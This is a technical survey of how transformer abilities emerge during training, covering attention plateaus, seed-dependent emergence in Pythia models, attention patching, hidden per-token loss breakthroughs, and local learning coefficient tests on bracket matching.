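At $w = 0$, the output is zero wherever the model attends, so attention has no gradient. The output weights have to improve first, using the small share of attention that the last vector already gets. After that, the output weights and attention speed up each other's growth. With $\tau = t/(T\sqrt{d})$, the solution is $w = \sinh\tau$ and $a = \cosh\tau - 1$. At $\tau = 0.1$, $w$ has reached 0.1 but $a$ only 0.005. Later, both grow exponentially until these equations no longer hold.

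Since $t$ appears only in the ratio $t/(T\sqrt{d})$, doubling the sequence length should roughly double the length of the plateau. Simulations of the simple model confirmed this. In ordinary two-layer transformers, the plateau also grew with sequence length, though a little less than proportionally. The effect was much stronger when the model had to recall which token had followed a given token earlier in the sequence, a task that transformers usually solve with an induction head. On this task, doubling the number of token pairs made the plateau nearly five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect this is because two attention layers have to learn their patterns together.

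Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved that the order in which a transformer's weights are trained can affect whether it learns a task. Their one-layer transformer has to detect whether a certain symbol occurs anywhere in a sequence. If training starts from uniform attention, takes one gradient step on the attention weights and then trains only the output weights, the model fails for at least one choice of symbol, however long training continues. The model succeeds if training takes one step on the output weights before the attention step.

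So attention can be the slowest part to learn and still depend on progress in other parts of the network. Gopalani and Hu removed the plateau by supplying the finished attention from outside. In normal training, attention has to improve through gradients that pass through the output weights, and these gradients help little until those weights have learned something.

### One prompt, ten training runs

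Most of the Pythia runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which covers models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. There are ten seeds per size, including the original run. Each run takes 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens, with checkpoints at powers of two up to step 512 and then every 1,000 steps.

Baherwani and colleagues tested four abilities:

- **Copying:** The prompt contains a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply.
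- **In-context repetition:** The model has to complete a word that appeared earlier, by predicting "tion" after "atten".
- **Pattern completion:** The model has to continue a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** The model has to work out from a sentence about Mary and John that Mary is the one receiving something.

For each ability, the main analysis uses a single prompt. The point of emergence is the first step $t$ at which the right token $y^*$ is the most probable continuation of the prompt $x$:

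$$\arg\max_{y}\, p_t(y \mid x) = y^*$$

Only checkpoints are available, so they take the midpoint between the last checkpoint that fails and the first that succeeds. They find these two by binary search, which requires that a model keeps the ability once it has gained it. They report that this held in practice.

All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the string, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the timing varied considerably between seeds of the same size. Zhao and colleagues had found that final outcomes across seeds fell into two clusters. Differences in timing could produce such clusters if training stops when only some of the runs have made the jump.

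The definition contains a threshold, but the probability of the right token, which is a continuous metric, also jumped. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), Baherwani's account of the work, describes a 410-million-weight model in which this probability stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval. Right-or-wrong scoring alone therefore can't explain the jump. The probability could still have grown steadily beforehand, but that growth would show only on a plot of the log-probability.

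The spacing of the checkpoints also limits what we can say about how quickly these changes happened. Around step 20,000, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is only 5% of the training up to that point, so a jump between neighboring checkpoints there is abrupt. But in-context repetition appeared early, and van der Wal and colleagues place the formation of induction heads at around step 1,000, when the gap between checkpoints is about as long as all the training before it.

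### How random is the timing?

"Random" here means that the timing differs between seeds. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences to the initial weights, but in these runs the seed also changes how the training text is divided into batches. A model might learn to copy early because its initial weights were favorable or because useful text came sooner in training. Separating these explanations would require runs that vary only the initial weights or only the batches.

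Van der Wal and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same models. They found that benchmark scores, internal representations of grammar and statistics of the weights followed very similar paths across seeds, except in two unstable runs of the 410-million-parameter model. In their view, core abilities emerge at a consistent stage of training whatever the seed.

Both findings can be right, because one concerns averages over many questions and the other concerns single prompts. Agreement between runs with different seeds on individual benchmark answers was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two runs can therefore have the same average score but get different questions right.

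Testing a single prompt can also make an ability look more unified than it is. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model began solving different examples of the same task at different times in the same run. An average over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually than the curve for any one of them. All ten of the largest models solved the main copying prompt, but only seven solved every copying prompt in a follow-up test. The researchers suggest, but didn't directly test, that a model may learn the copying procedure all at once and learn to apply it to different inputs at different times.

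### Attention from a later checkpoint

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching is more targeted than ablation. Baherwani and colleagues narrowed it further by transferring only a head's attention weights, which determine where it attends. A head computes a matrix $S$ of these weights and a matrix $V$ of values, which hold the information it can collect from each position. Its output is built from the product $SV$.

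They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint with the ability and saved each head's attention matrix, $S'$. Then they ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint and replaced one head's output $SV$ with $S'V$. The values, the MLP layers and the other heads still came from the earlier checkpoint. They repeated this for every head, ranked the heads by how much the probability of the correct token rose, and then patched up to 16 of the top heads together.

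With the combined patch, the older checkpoint recovered most of the jump and could give the right answer without any change to its weights. Patching more heads usually helped more, so the ability didn't depend on a single head. In the copying example, two of the top heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to recognizable patterns, with one attending to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy. According to Baherwani's own account, patching these two heads was enough to recover most of the improvement in that run.

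In the indirect object identification task, one head gave much of its attention to John, the wrong name, before the jump and most of it to Mary, the correct name, afterward. The change redirected attention that the head was already giving to names.

This is better evidence than a match in timing, and it supports the paper's claim that attention was a bottleneck just before the jump. But the patch can only work if the older model can already use the information the heads collect. Its values must carry the identity of the copied number, and its later layers must turn that into a prediction. The test therefore also shows that much of the mechanism existed before the model could do the task.

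The experiment doesn't show how that part formed or how long it took. The donor checkpoint is usually only 1,000 steps ahead, so the model being patched may lack just one piece. If the same attention patterns had no effect on a checkpoint 20,000 steps earlier, something else would have been missing then. Patching them into a series of earlier checkpoints would show when the rest of the computation became ready. Transferring the values or MLP outputs instead would show whether the attention patterns were the only piece missing at the end.

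The main task on a copying prompt is finding the right earlier token, and the patch also supplies the result of that search, because $S'$ contains it for this particular prompt. The older model doesn't gain the query and key weights that would let it search a new prompt. When the experimenters patch both heads, the copying head doesn't need the previous-token head to find its target, because the patch already sets that target. Any further benefit from the previous-token head has to come through the values or through other heads.

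### Which heads count

Before choosing the top 16 heads, Baherwani and colleagues excluded every head whose attention to the first token had increased at all positions. Many of the heads with the largest effects, especially in early checkpoints, were becoming attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token regardless of the text. The researchers wanted to concentrate on heads with interpretable patterns, so such patterns were to be expected in the heads that remained.

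The excluded heads might matter too. A head that attends only to the first token may contribute little to the prediction, so turning a head into a sink could remove interference from it. The jump would then come partly from new attention patterns and partly from the loss of old ones, much as test accuracy in modular addition jumped when the memorizing components faded. Analyzing the sinks separately in the patching data could probably distinguish these effects.

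Choosing the heads with the largest gains and then measuring their joint effect on the same prompt also makes the effect look larger than it would on a new prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which patches heads in a different setting, compares the chosen heads with an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. An even better check would be to choose heads on some prompts and test them on others.

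Baherwani and colleagues measured how much the chosen heads overlap between copying prompts. In the 410-million-weight models, two prompts shared about 6 of their top 16 heads on average, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. The overlap was 10 heads in one run and 2 in another. This supports a partly shared circuit but falls well short of showing that each model uses one fixed set of heads to copy.

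Patching in general can also create internal states the model never produces on its own, or activate normally dormant pathways, as *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) warns. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a control that moves activations between checkpoints without changing the input, to measure the disruption from crossing checkpoints. In the Pythia test, such disruption would more likely lower the probability of the right answer than raise it. It is harder to rule out that patching activated a dormant pathway, though the same heads show the pattern without patching 1,000 steps later.

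### Three relevant bits out of sixteen

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for predicting ordinary text. Baherwani and colleagues therefore designed a task in which it is known exactly. A linear map turns 16 random bits into 16 new ones, each of which depends on three of the old bits:

$$x_{\text{new}} = A\,x_{\text{old}} \bmod 2$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ has three ones and zeros elsewhere, and the matrix stays the same throughout a training run. If a row picks out cells 2, 7 and 11, the new bit is 1 when an odd number of those cells contain a 1. A model that uses only two of the three cells can do no better than guess, so a nearly correct pattern gets almost no reward. Each row has 560 possible sets of three cells.

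The model was a one-layer transformer with eight heads. Its total loss during training had long plateaus and sharp drops. Separating the loss by output position showed that each drop came from learning one new bit, so the model learned the matrix row by row. At one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the attention of two heads narrowed at the same time, and together they covered the three cells in the row. Other seeds learned the rows in a different order. The loss curve resembles saddle-to-saddle dynamics, but nobody has proved that this transformer follows them.

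The researchers then added a multiple of $A$ to the attention scores of every head, which pushed the heads toward the right cells. The plateaus disappeared, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version with eight relevant cells per row, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the added term finished in under 1,000.

This intervention acts during training, so it gives more direct evidence about the cause of the delay than patching does. But $A$ is nearly everything the model has to discover, which makes the intervention's success less surprising. Once the heads attend to the right three cells, the other layers only have to compute whether the number of ones is odd. The experiment shows that finding the pattern is slow in a task designed around finding it, but we can't infer how much of the delay in Pythia has the same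 cause.

The task seems to be harder when there are more possible patterns of relevant cells. With 16 cells, it was hardest when about half were relevant, which is also when there are the most possible patterns (12,870 for eight relevant cells, compared with 16 for one). With 32 cells, the model learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except when one cell or all cells were relevant. Baherwani compares this to a search in which each head tries patterns independently. More heads helped, even when each had to be smaller, which might explain why larger models learn to copy earlier.

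A second task had a simpler pattern but longer sequences. Each cell depended on itself and its two neighbors in the previous state, under one of 256 rules that the model had to infer from the context. The plateau grew with the number of cells, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With help toward the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every size. (The researchers kept the number of tokens per batch constant, so longer sequences also meant fewer examples per step, which may account for part of the slowdown in the unaided models.)

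Attention to fixed positions helps on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues also trained an MLP-Mixer, an architecture that replaces attention with a learned way of mixing positions. It learned the linear map about ten times faster than the transformer but did worse on the second task. Copying in Pythia, however, requires the model to find a position from the content of the text. The researchers acknowledge that attention patterns that depend on content may form differently, and that their Pythia results cover only fairly simple abilities in models with less than a billion weights.

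### Patterns that form one after another

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) studied how several heads divide up such patterns. In their main experiment, the next token depends on the 12 tokens before it, which fall into three groups of four that differ in influence. By step 60, all three of the model's heads attended to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

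The model learned the three groups in separate stages because they differed in influence. When all three mattered equally, it learned one first and then the other two together. Getting past the first group also required small random differences between the heads, since heads that started with identical attention weights never did. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) derives a similar sequence in a different model, where the heads quickly learn a shared direction and then specialize more slowly.

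Yüksel and colleagues also compared the full model during training with models that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of each restricted model in turn. They conclude that the model learns each attention pattern together with the weights that process the information it collects. Because both form in the same stage in this task, patching attention alone into a checkpoint from before that stage would presumably have much less effect than it did in Pythia.

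The form of attention can also affect whether the change is abrupt. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analyzed a head that learns to copy the previous token, the first half of an induction circuit. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable for a given amount of training data. With ordinary softmax attention, the most probable pattern switches abruptly at about 300 training examples, and the loss drops with it. Without softmax, the copying pattern takes over gradually. Results from sampling and standard training both agreed with the calculation.

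Gopalani and Hu, however, found sudden drops in models without softmax. The results don't conflict, because Lavie and colleagues vary the amount of data, while Gopalani and Hu follow a single run over time.

### Different heads by the end of training

Patching at the point of emergence identifies the heads that matter at that point, but those heads may not keep their roles. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads at about ten checkpoints in each of three larger models, including Pythia with 1 billion weights. The first induction circuits formed within about the first 2% of training. Of all the heads in either the early set or the final set, only about a third were in both. Some early induction heads later became attention sinks, and ablating them then had little effect. Others began to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and the model still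 needed them to continue repeated sequences.

Pythia models also change which heads they use for grammar as they train. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the heads they use to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. In the 1-billion-weight model, two heads in layer 15 did almost all of this matching at first. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 143,000 as at step 2,000, and the leading heads often changed after the behavior had settled.

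## Three-digit addition and the jumps hidden in a smooth loss curve

A loss averaged over millions of tokens can hide jumps on single tokens, just as an average over many copying prompts can hide the jumps on single prompts in Pythia. Several research groups think a language model's smooth loss curve consists of many small, sudden gains, and one group has developed a method for finding them.

### Ten drops that average to a straight line

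Suppose a model learns ten skills, and its loss on skill $i$ falls from 1 to 0 along an S-shaped curve, much as in a deep linear network:

$$\ell_i(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(t - m_i)/250}}$$

The midpoints $m_i$ are at steps 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000. Each loss takes about 1,100 steps to fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

| Step | Loss on the skill with midpoint 5,000 | Average loss on all ten skills |
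|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 4,500 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 5,500 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 6,000 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

The loss on the single skill drops sharply around step 5,000, while the average keeps falling by 0.05 every 500 steps. If each drop took only 440 steps, the average would look like a staircase. With a hundred such skills spaced 100 steps apart, the average would look like a straight line again.

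Depending on their spacing, step-like gains can add up to any falling curve, as *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out. But gradual gains can also add up to a smooth curve. In *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025), the error on each subtask shrinks exponentially, without a plateau, and the total error follows a power law. A smooth loss curve can therefore hide jumps, but it isn't evidence for them.

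### Skills in order of frequency

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of model size and of training time. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives this from three assumptions. A model learns discrete skills, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most useful skills first. The skills' frequencies follow a power law, so the $k$-th most common skill matters for a share $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of all tokens.

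Suppose each token depends on one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the token from $b$ to $a$. After $n$ skills, the average loss exceeds $a$ by

$$L_n - a = (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}$$

Learning the $n$-th skill removes only about $\alpha/n$ of this excess loss. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.083 for the Pythia models, so the thousandth skill lowers the excess loss by less than 0.01%, too little to notice on a plot.

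If every skill takes up the same number of weights, $n$ grows in proportion to the model's size, and the excess loss falls as the size to the power $-\alpha$. For training time, Michaud and colleagues assume that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn. The excess loss then falls as the number of steps to the power $-\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested its theory on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asks whether the number of ones among three particular bits out of 100 is odd, and the most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The network's loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the average loss followed a smooth power law. The exponent for training time was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because the rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than expected.

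Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging over tasks can hide sudden drops in loss. In their version with 64 tasks, the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on the median task. They also built tasks that each combine two parities, one specific to the task and one shared with other tasks. The loss on one of these tasks dropped when the network learned the task's own parity, and again when it learned the shared one. They warn that a jump on a task doesn't show whether the network has gained one reusable computation or several partial ones.

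### Does language have discrete skills?

The parity tasks have discrete skills by design, but ordinary text may not. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, but acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume that learning is smooth.

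They also looked for the skills directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similar their loss gradients were in the smallest Pythia model. Many groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. On a logarithmic plot, the sizes of the groups fell with a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. Michaud and colleagues consider this a match because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But the method is too imprecise to test the prediction, because the slope is $-(\alpha+1)$, so −1.24 would mean an $\alpha$ of 0.24, nearly three times the measured value.

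Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token of a validation set. The curves had similar shapes but very different midpoints. Using the midpoints and one shared shape, they closely reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell. In the examples they show, the loss on a given token also dropped at about the same time in three separate runs.

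These results suggest that much of the learning on a given token happens within a limited period, though not necessarily a short one, since a fitted S-curve can be wide or narrow. The midpoints are useful either way. In a smaller model, giving more weight to texts with many tokens whose loss was about to drop made the validation loss fall 11% faster.

Networks can also learn discrete skills gradually. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives subtasks with power-law frequencies from assumptions about the data, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. The later abilities of the models in *In-Context Algebra* fit this description.

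### Splitting one token's loss by direction

If predicting a token depends on several skills, the token's loss curve may be smooth even though the model learns each skill suddenly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore splits each token's loss into parts that belong to different directions in weight space.

They first choose the directions. At regular intervals during training, they compute the direction in which the loss surface curves most strongly (the top eigenvector of the Hessian), excluding the directions they already have. Some of these directions reflect oscillation of the weights more than learning, so they drop any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole run.

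Next, they calculate how much each direction $b$ contributes to the change in the loss on token $x$ between two checkpoints:

$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x; w_t)\rangle\,\langle b, w_{t+1} - w_t\rangle$$

The first factor measures how steeply the loss on this token rises along $b$, and the second measures how far the weights moved along $b$. The full method adds a correction for curvature. If the factors are 2 and −0.1, the direction contributes −0.2. Another direction may contribute +0.15, so the token's loss falls by only 0.05. Adding up one direction's contributions over time gives a curve called the projected loss.

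For each direction, they discard the tokens whose projected loss rises and cluster the rest with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups similar curves and sets aside outliers. Finally, they date the change in each curve $f$ by finding the time $t$ that maximizes

$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

with $\Delta = 100$ steps in the addition experiment. They describe this as the point of greatest acceleration and the start of a breakthrough. As printed, though, the formula picks the end of the drop when the curve is falling, because that is where the slope rises fastest, from steeply negative to nearly flat. A cluster has a "hidden breakthrough" if its average date falls after the ordinary loss curve has flattened out.

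### Digits and carries

The main test used a transformer with three layers and about 9 million weights that adds three-digit numbers. In 358 + 261 = 0619, the hundreds digit depends on a carry from the tens, while the tens digit needs no carry. Kangaslahti and colleagues knew which of the 5,000 output digits in their test set needed a carry, so they could check whether any cluster matched the skill of carrying. They used 50 directions, one for every 200 steps of training.

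Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely grouped the digits by position, because the model learns the four positions at different times. It did not separate the digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. In the best cluster, 51.4% of the digits needed a carry. With random input digits, a carry reaches the hundreds place about half the time, so a cluster of only hundreds digits would do almost as well.

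With the projected losses, carries made up 97.3% of the best cluster, which included 73.6% of all carries that the algorithm hadn't set aside. By the researchers' criterion, 35.5% of the clusters had a hidden breakthrough after step 1,000, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves.

The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because its result is the best cluster from up to 50 directions, while the result for the ordinary loss comes from a single attempt. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the type of basis and the clustering settings because they worked well on this same task. But the number of attempts can't explain the whole difference, since the best cluster from splitting the loss by 50 individual weights had 79.2% carries.

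### Random directions also find carrying

If carrying had its own direction in weight space, the choice of directions should matter a lot. Kangaslahti and colleagues tried two alternatives, random directions and high-curvature directions computed from the checkpoints in shuffled order:

| Directions | Carries in the best cluster | Share of carries it includes | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
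|---|---|---|---|
| High curvature | 97.3% | 73.6% | 35.5% |
| High curvature, shuffled checkpoints | 85.6% | 69.9% | 30.4% |
| Random | 90.2% | 65.5% | 3.1% |

Random directions reveal the carrying cluster almost as well. On average, 50 random directions in a space of 9 million dimensions capture only a few millionths of the squared distance the weights travel, so none of them is likely to be specific to carrying. They probably work because digits that need a carry have similar gradients, and similar gradients have similar components along any direction. This makes it more credible that the examples in the cluster are related, but makes the cluster weaker evidence of where in the weights the skill is.

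The hidden breakthroughs, however, nearly disappear with random directions instead of high-curvature ones. The late dates for carrying therefore depend on the choice of directions as well as on the examples themselves. Kangaslahti and colleagues didn't compare clustering algorithms. They also required at least 150 digits per cluster, 3% of the test set, so the method would miss a rarer skill.

### Would gradual learning look the same?

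HDBSCAN groups curves by similarity, whether or not they contain a jump. Least squares training has no sudden changes, but examples that depend on the same component of the error still improve together, so clustering could group them.

The dating formula doesn't exclude gradual learning either, because it returns a date for every curve. It tests whether a change comes late, not whether it is abrupt. For example, a projected loss might fall along an S-curve with its midpoint at step 3,000, taking about 4,400 steps to get from 90% to 10% of its starting value. The formula would date this curve to around step 4,300, well after step 1,000, so a cluster of such curves would count as a hidden breakthrough. The evidence would be more convincing if it included how long each drop takes compared with the training before it, and the same analysis of a model known to learn gradually.

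Some of the plotted curves change quickly, so the method may well find real jumps. But a jump in the projected loss isn't necessarily a gain in ability. A sudden fall of 0.3 along one direction can coincide with a rise of 0.3 along another, leaving the model no better at predicting the token. In the parity experiments, the network suddenly starts solving each task, and the jumps disappear only in the average over tasks. A jump in the projected loss, however, can be absent even from the loss on a single token.

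### Commas, lists and prepositions

Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied the method to a 40-million-weight transformer they trained on English Wikipedia. They started with 30 directions and dropped 4. For 22 of the remaining 26, they could describe at least one cluster simply, by the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it. A description counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of the cluster at some position.

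One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the projected loss moved in opposite ways for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and for noun phrases that only look similar, such as items in a list. Clusters of ordinary loss curves showed breakthroughs only very early in training, and the only skill they revealed was continuing a word split into several tokens.

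The examples are plausible, but 22 out of 26 is hard to judge without a baseline. A few parts of speech make up most English text, and each direction had several chances to produce a describable cluster. The researchers don't report how often random groups of tokens would pass the same test. They also had no list of the correct skills to compare with, as they did for addition.

### Groups of examples or mechanisms?

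A cluster shows that the same weight changes had similar effects on the loss for a group of tokens. The model might use one circuit for carrying digits in all of them, or separate circuits for the tens and the hundreds that happened to develop together. Kangaslahti and colleagues didn't ablate or patch any components, so we can't tell from their results which is true. Michaud and colleagues say their own gradient clusters provide examples of skills to study, not an understanding of the mechanism.

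Researchers could test the chosen directions directly by taking the trained addition model, undoing the movement of its weights along the direction with the best carrying cluster, and checking whether it gets carries wrong but still adds digits that don't need one. They could also block movement along that direction during training and see whether the model learns to carry later than usual. Random directions also yield carrying clusters, so researchers would need to run the same tests on them as a control.

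A method based on changes in the loss may also miss the formation of a mechanism. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes internal features that represent intermediate steps of a computation and form before the loss starts to fall. Ablation shows that the model needs them for the task. As long as such a feature does not affect the output, it does not affect the projected loss either.

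### Longer words in imitation Shakespeare

Other researchers have looked for hidden transitions in the text a model writes. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds and regularly generating text from the model. Around epochs 230–250, the average length of correctly spelled words began to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different misspelled words peaked before collapsing. The distribution of correct words across short stretches of text also changed, while the loss fell smoothly.

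Hong and Hong generated text by always choosing the most probable character. This creates a threshold, so the output can switch from "y" to "yo" all at once while the probabilities change slowly. They argue that a scoring threshold can't explain the change because several continuous statistics shifted together, but those statistics aren't independent evidence, since they all come from the same text and longer words affect every one of them. The correct vocabulary also grew fastest over the 150 epochs after epoch 250, so the change wasn't very abrupt. Tracking the probabilities of individual characters would show whether the model changed suddenly or only its most likely output did.

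## Bracket matching in Pythia-1B as a test of the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) could help show which parts of a model changed, because researchers can estimate it for a single attention head or MLP layer. It is lower when more of the nearby weight settings do almost as well. Clustering tokens whose losses drop together doesn't show which parts changed. In the work on small transformers, though, researchers mostly identified stages from the LLC first and then looked for matching structures. A fairer test is to start with a mechanism found by intervention, without the LLC, and check whether the LLC identifies the same components at the same times.

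In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) describe what they call the first such test on a pretrained language model. They expected that the more a component contributes to the task, the more removing it would matter and the harder it would be to change its weights without changing the output.

The LLC reflects how many constraints there are on the weights, while ablation measures the size of an effect, so the two don't have to agree. Suppose a component contributes $s\theta$ to the output, with $\theta = 1$ after training, and the loss is half the squared error. For every nonzero $s$, the loss rises quadratically as $\theta$ moves away from 1, so the LLC is always 1/2. Ablating the component by setting $\theta$ to zero raises the loss by $s^2/2$, which can be tiny or huge depending on $s$. Whether the two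 measures agree in a real model has to be tested.

### Brackets and a stack

The task uses strings of nested brackets such as ( [ ] ). The main version has four types of bracket and up to 16 levels of nesting. Wherever the next token is a closing bracket, the model must predict the one that matches the most recent bracket still open. The standard algorithm keeps a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its match appears. The researchers therefore know the nesting depth and the type of bracket on top of the stack at every position, and can look for both inside the model.

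Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion weights, learned to match brackets gradually and only in part. At the end of training, its most probable next token was the right closing bracket at 59.5% of the 5,475 tested positions. At another 31.0%, the top prediction was an opening bracket, which is usually also a legal continuation, so the 59.5% score somewhat understates the model's skill. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86.0% of the time. Because the skill developed without a jump, the experiment can test whether the LLC tracks a mechanism as it develops, but not whether the LLC marks an abrupt transition.

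Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues removed each component in turn. They also started from an ablated model and restored components until the model had regained 80% of its original preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one. They then worked out the components' roles from attention patterns, patching and other standard methods. The resulting circuit has 26 components in five stages (layers are numbered from 0):

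| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | all eight heads and the MLP in layer 0 |
| Update the stack | MLPs in layers 1–5, three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Find the type of bracket to close | five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn the type into a closing bracket | MLP in layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | MLPs in layers 13–15 |

To test the circuit, the researchers identified 24 directions in the model's internal activity that encode the contents of the stack. Removing these directions from the outputs of the stack-updating components lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

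This is much better evidence than showing that the model's internal activity contains information about nesting depth. A linear probe (a linear formula fitted to that activity) could predict depth well even before training, when the model wasn't using the information to match brackets. In the version with two bracket types, the probe explained 86% of the variance in depth.

The circuit is a good but incomplete reference. When the researchers kept only the directions for the token, stack, position and answer, the model retained 76% of its preference for the correct bracket. They ran this test at the final checkpoint, and Xu found that induction heads in the same model often changed roles during training, so some components outside the 26 may have helped with brackets earlier.

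### Adding up curvature or counting directions

Ji and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a checkpoint's original predictions and its new ones to measure the effect of changing a component's weights. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum, even in the middle of training. The drawback is that the divergence measures how tightly the weights are tied to the model's current predictions, whether or not those predictions are right.

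The researchers kept the changes to the weights small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged. Within this region, the divergence is almost exactly quadratic. When they moved the weights in random directions by about 2.5% of their typical size, the divergence differed from a quadratic by a median of 0.04%.

For a quadratic bowl, the LLC estimate has a simple formula. If $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, then

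$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \gamma/(n\beta)}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull toward the solution and $n\beta$ is the weight given to the loss. The ratio $\gamma/(n\beta)$ acts as a soft cutoff on curvature. A direction with curvature far above the cutoff adds about 1/2 to the estimate, and one far below it adds almost nothing. If the cutoff is higher than all the curvatures, the estimate is roughly proportional to their sum. If it is very low, the estimate is half the number of directions that aren't flat.

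The same estimator can therefore measure overall curvature or count constrained directions, depending on its settings. Suppose a component has two directions, each with ten times the cutoff curvature, which gives an estimate of 0.91. If both curvatures double, their sum also doubles, but the estimate rises only to 0.95. If a third direction with the original curvature appears instead, the sum rises by half and the estimate reaches 1.36. A count therefore responds to new constraints but barely changes when existing ones strengthen.

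Ji and colleagues computed the curvatures for all 144 components at all 154 public checkpoints, and compared the sum and the count with the effect of removing each component. They also measured how much faster or slower the divergence rises than a quadratic, which is the part of the LLC estimate that curvature does not capture.

### A trend shared by the whole model

For each component, they compared changes in overall curvature between neighboring checkpoints with changes in the effect of ablation. After adjusting for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the median rank correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components. When they repeated the measurement on new strings for 33 components, the correlation was 0.55.

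Most of this agreement isn't specific to the component. Replacing each component's ablation curve with the median curve for the whole model still gave a correlation of 0.50, and replacing it with the curve of a randomly chosen other component gave 0.26. A change in a head's overall curvature is therefore about as informative about the whole model as about that head. The correlation was also only slightly higher for the 26 circuit components (0.56) than for the other 118 (0.49).

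To find out why a component's curvature changes, the researchers built hybrid models with some weights from an earlier checkpoint and the rest from a later one. They attributed 44% of the change mainly to weights in later layers, 35% to weights in earlier layers and 21% to the component's own weights. Curvature rose late in training mainly because the components received different inputs. The changes in the components' own weights would have lowered it if nothing else had changed.

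A change in curvature therefore can't show where in the model the weights changed. It may still reflect a real change in mechanism, since a head can become part of a circuit when a later layer starts using its output.

The count of constrained directions was more specific, as its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and 0.13 with the model-wide median. But the correlation with the component's own effect was only 0.09 inside the circuit, where it should have been highest, compared with 0.47 outside it. The difference remained when the researchers looked at heads and MLPs separately.

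They explain that the circuit components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which hardly affects a count of constrained directions. If so, the count might still detect a mechanism when it first forms, but here it did not track the growth of existing components.

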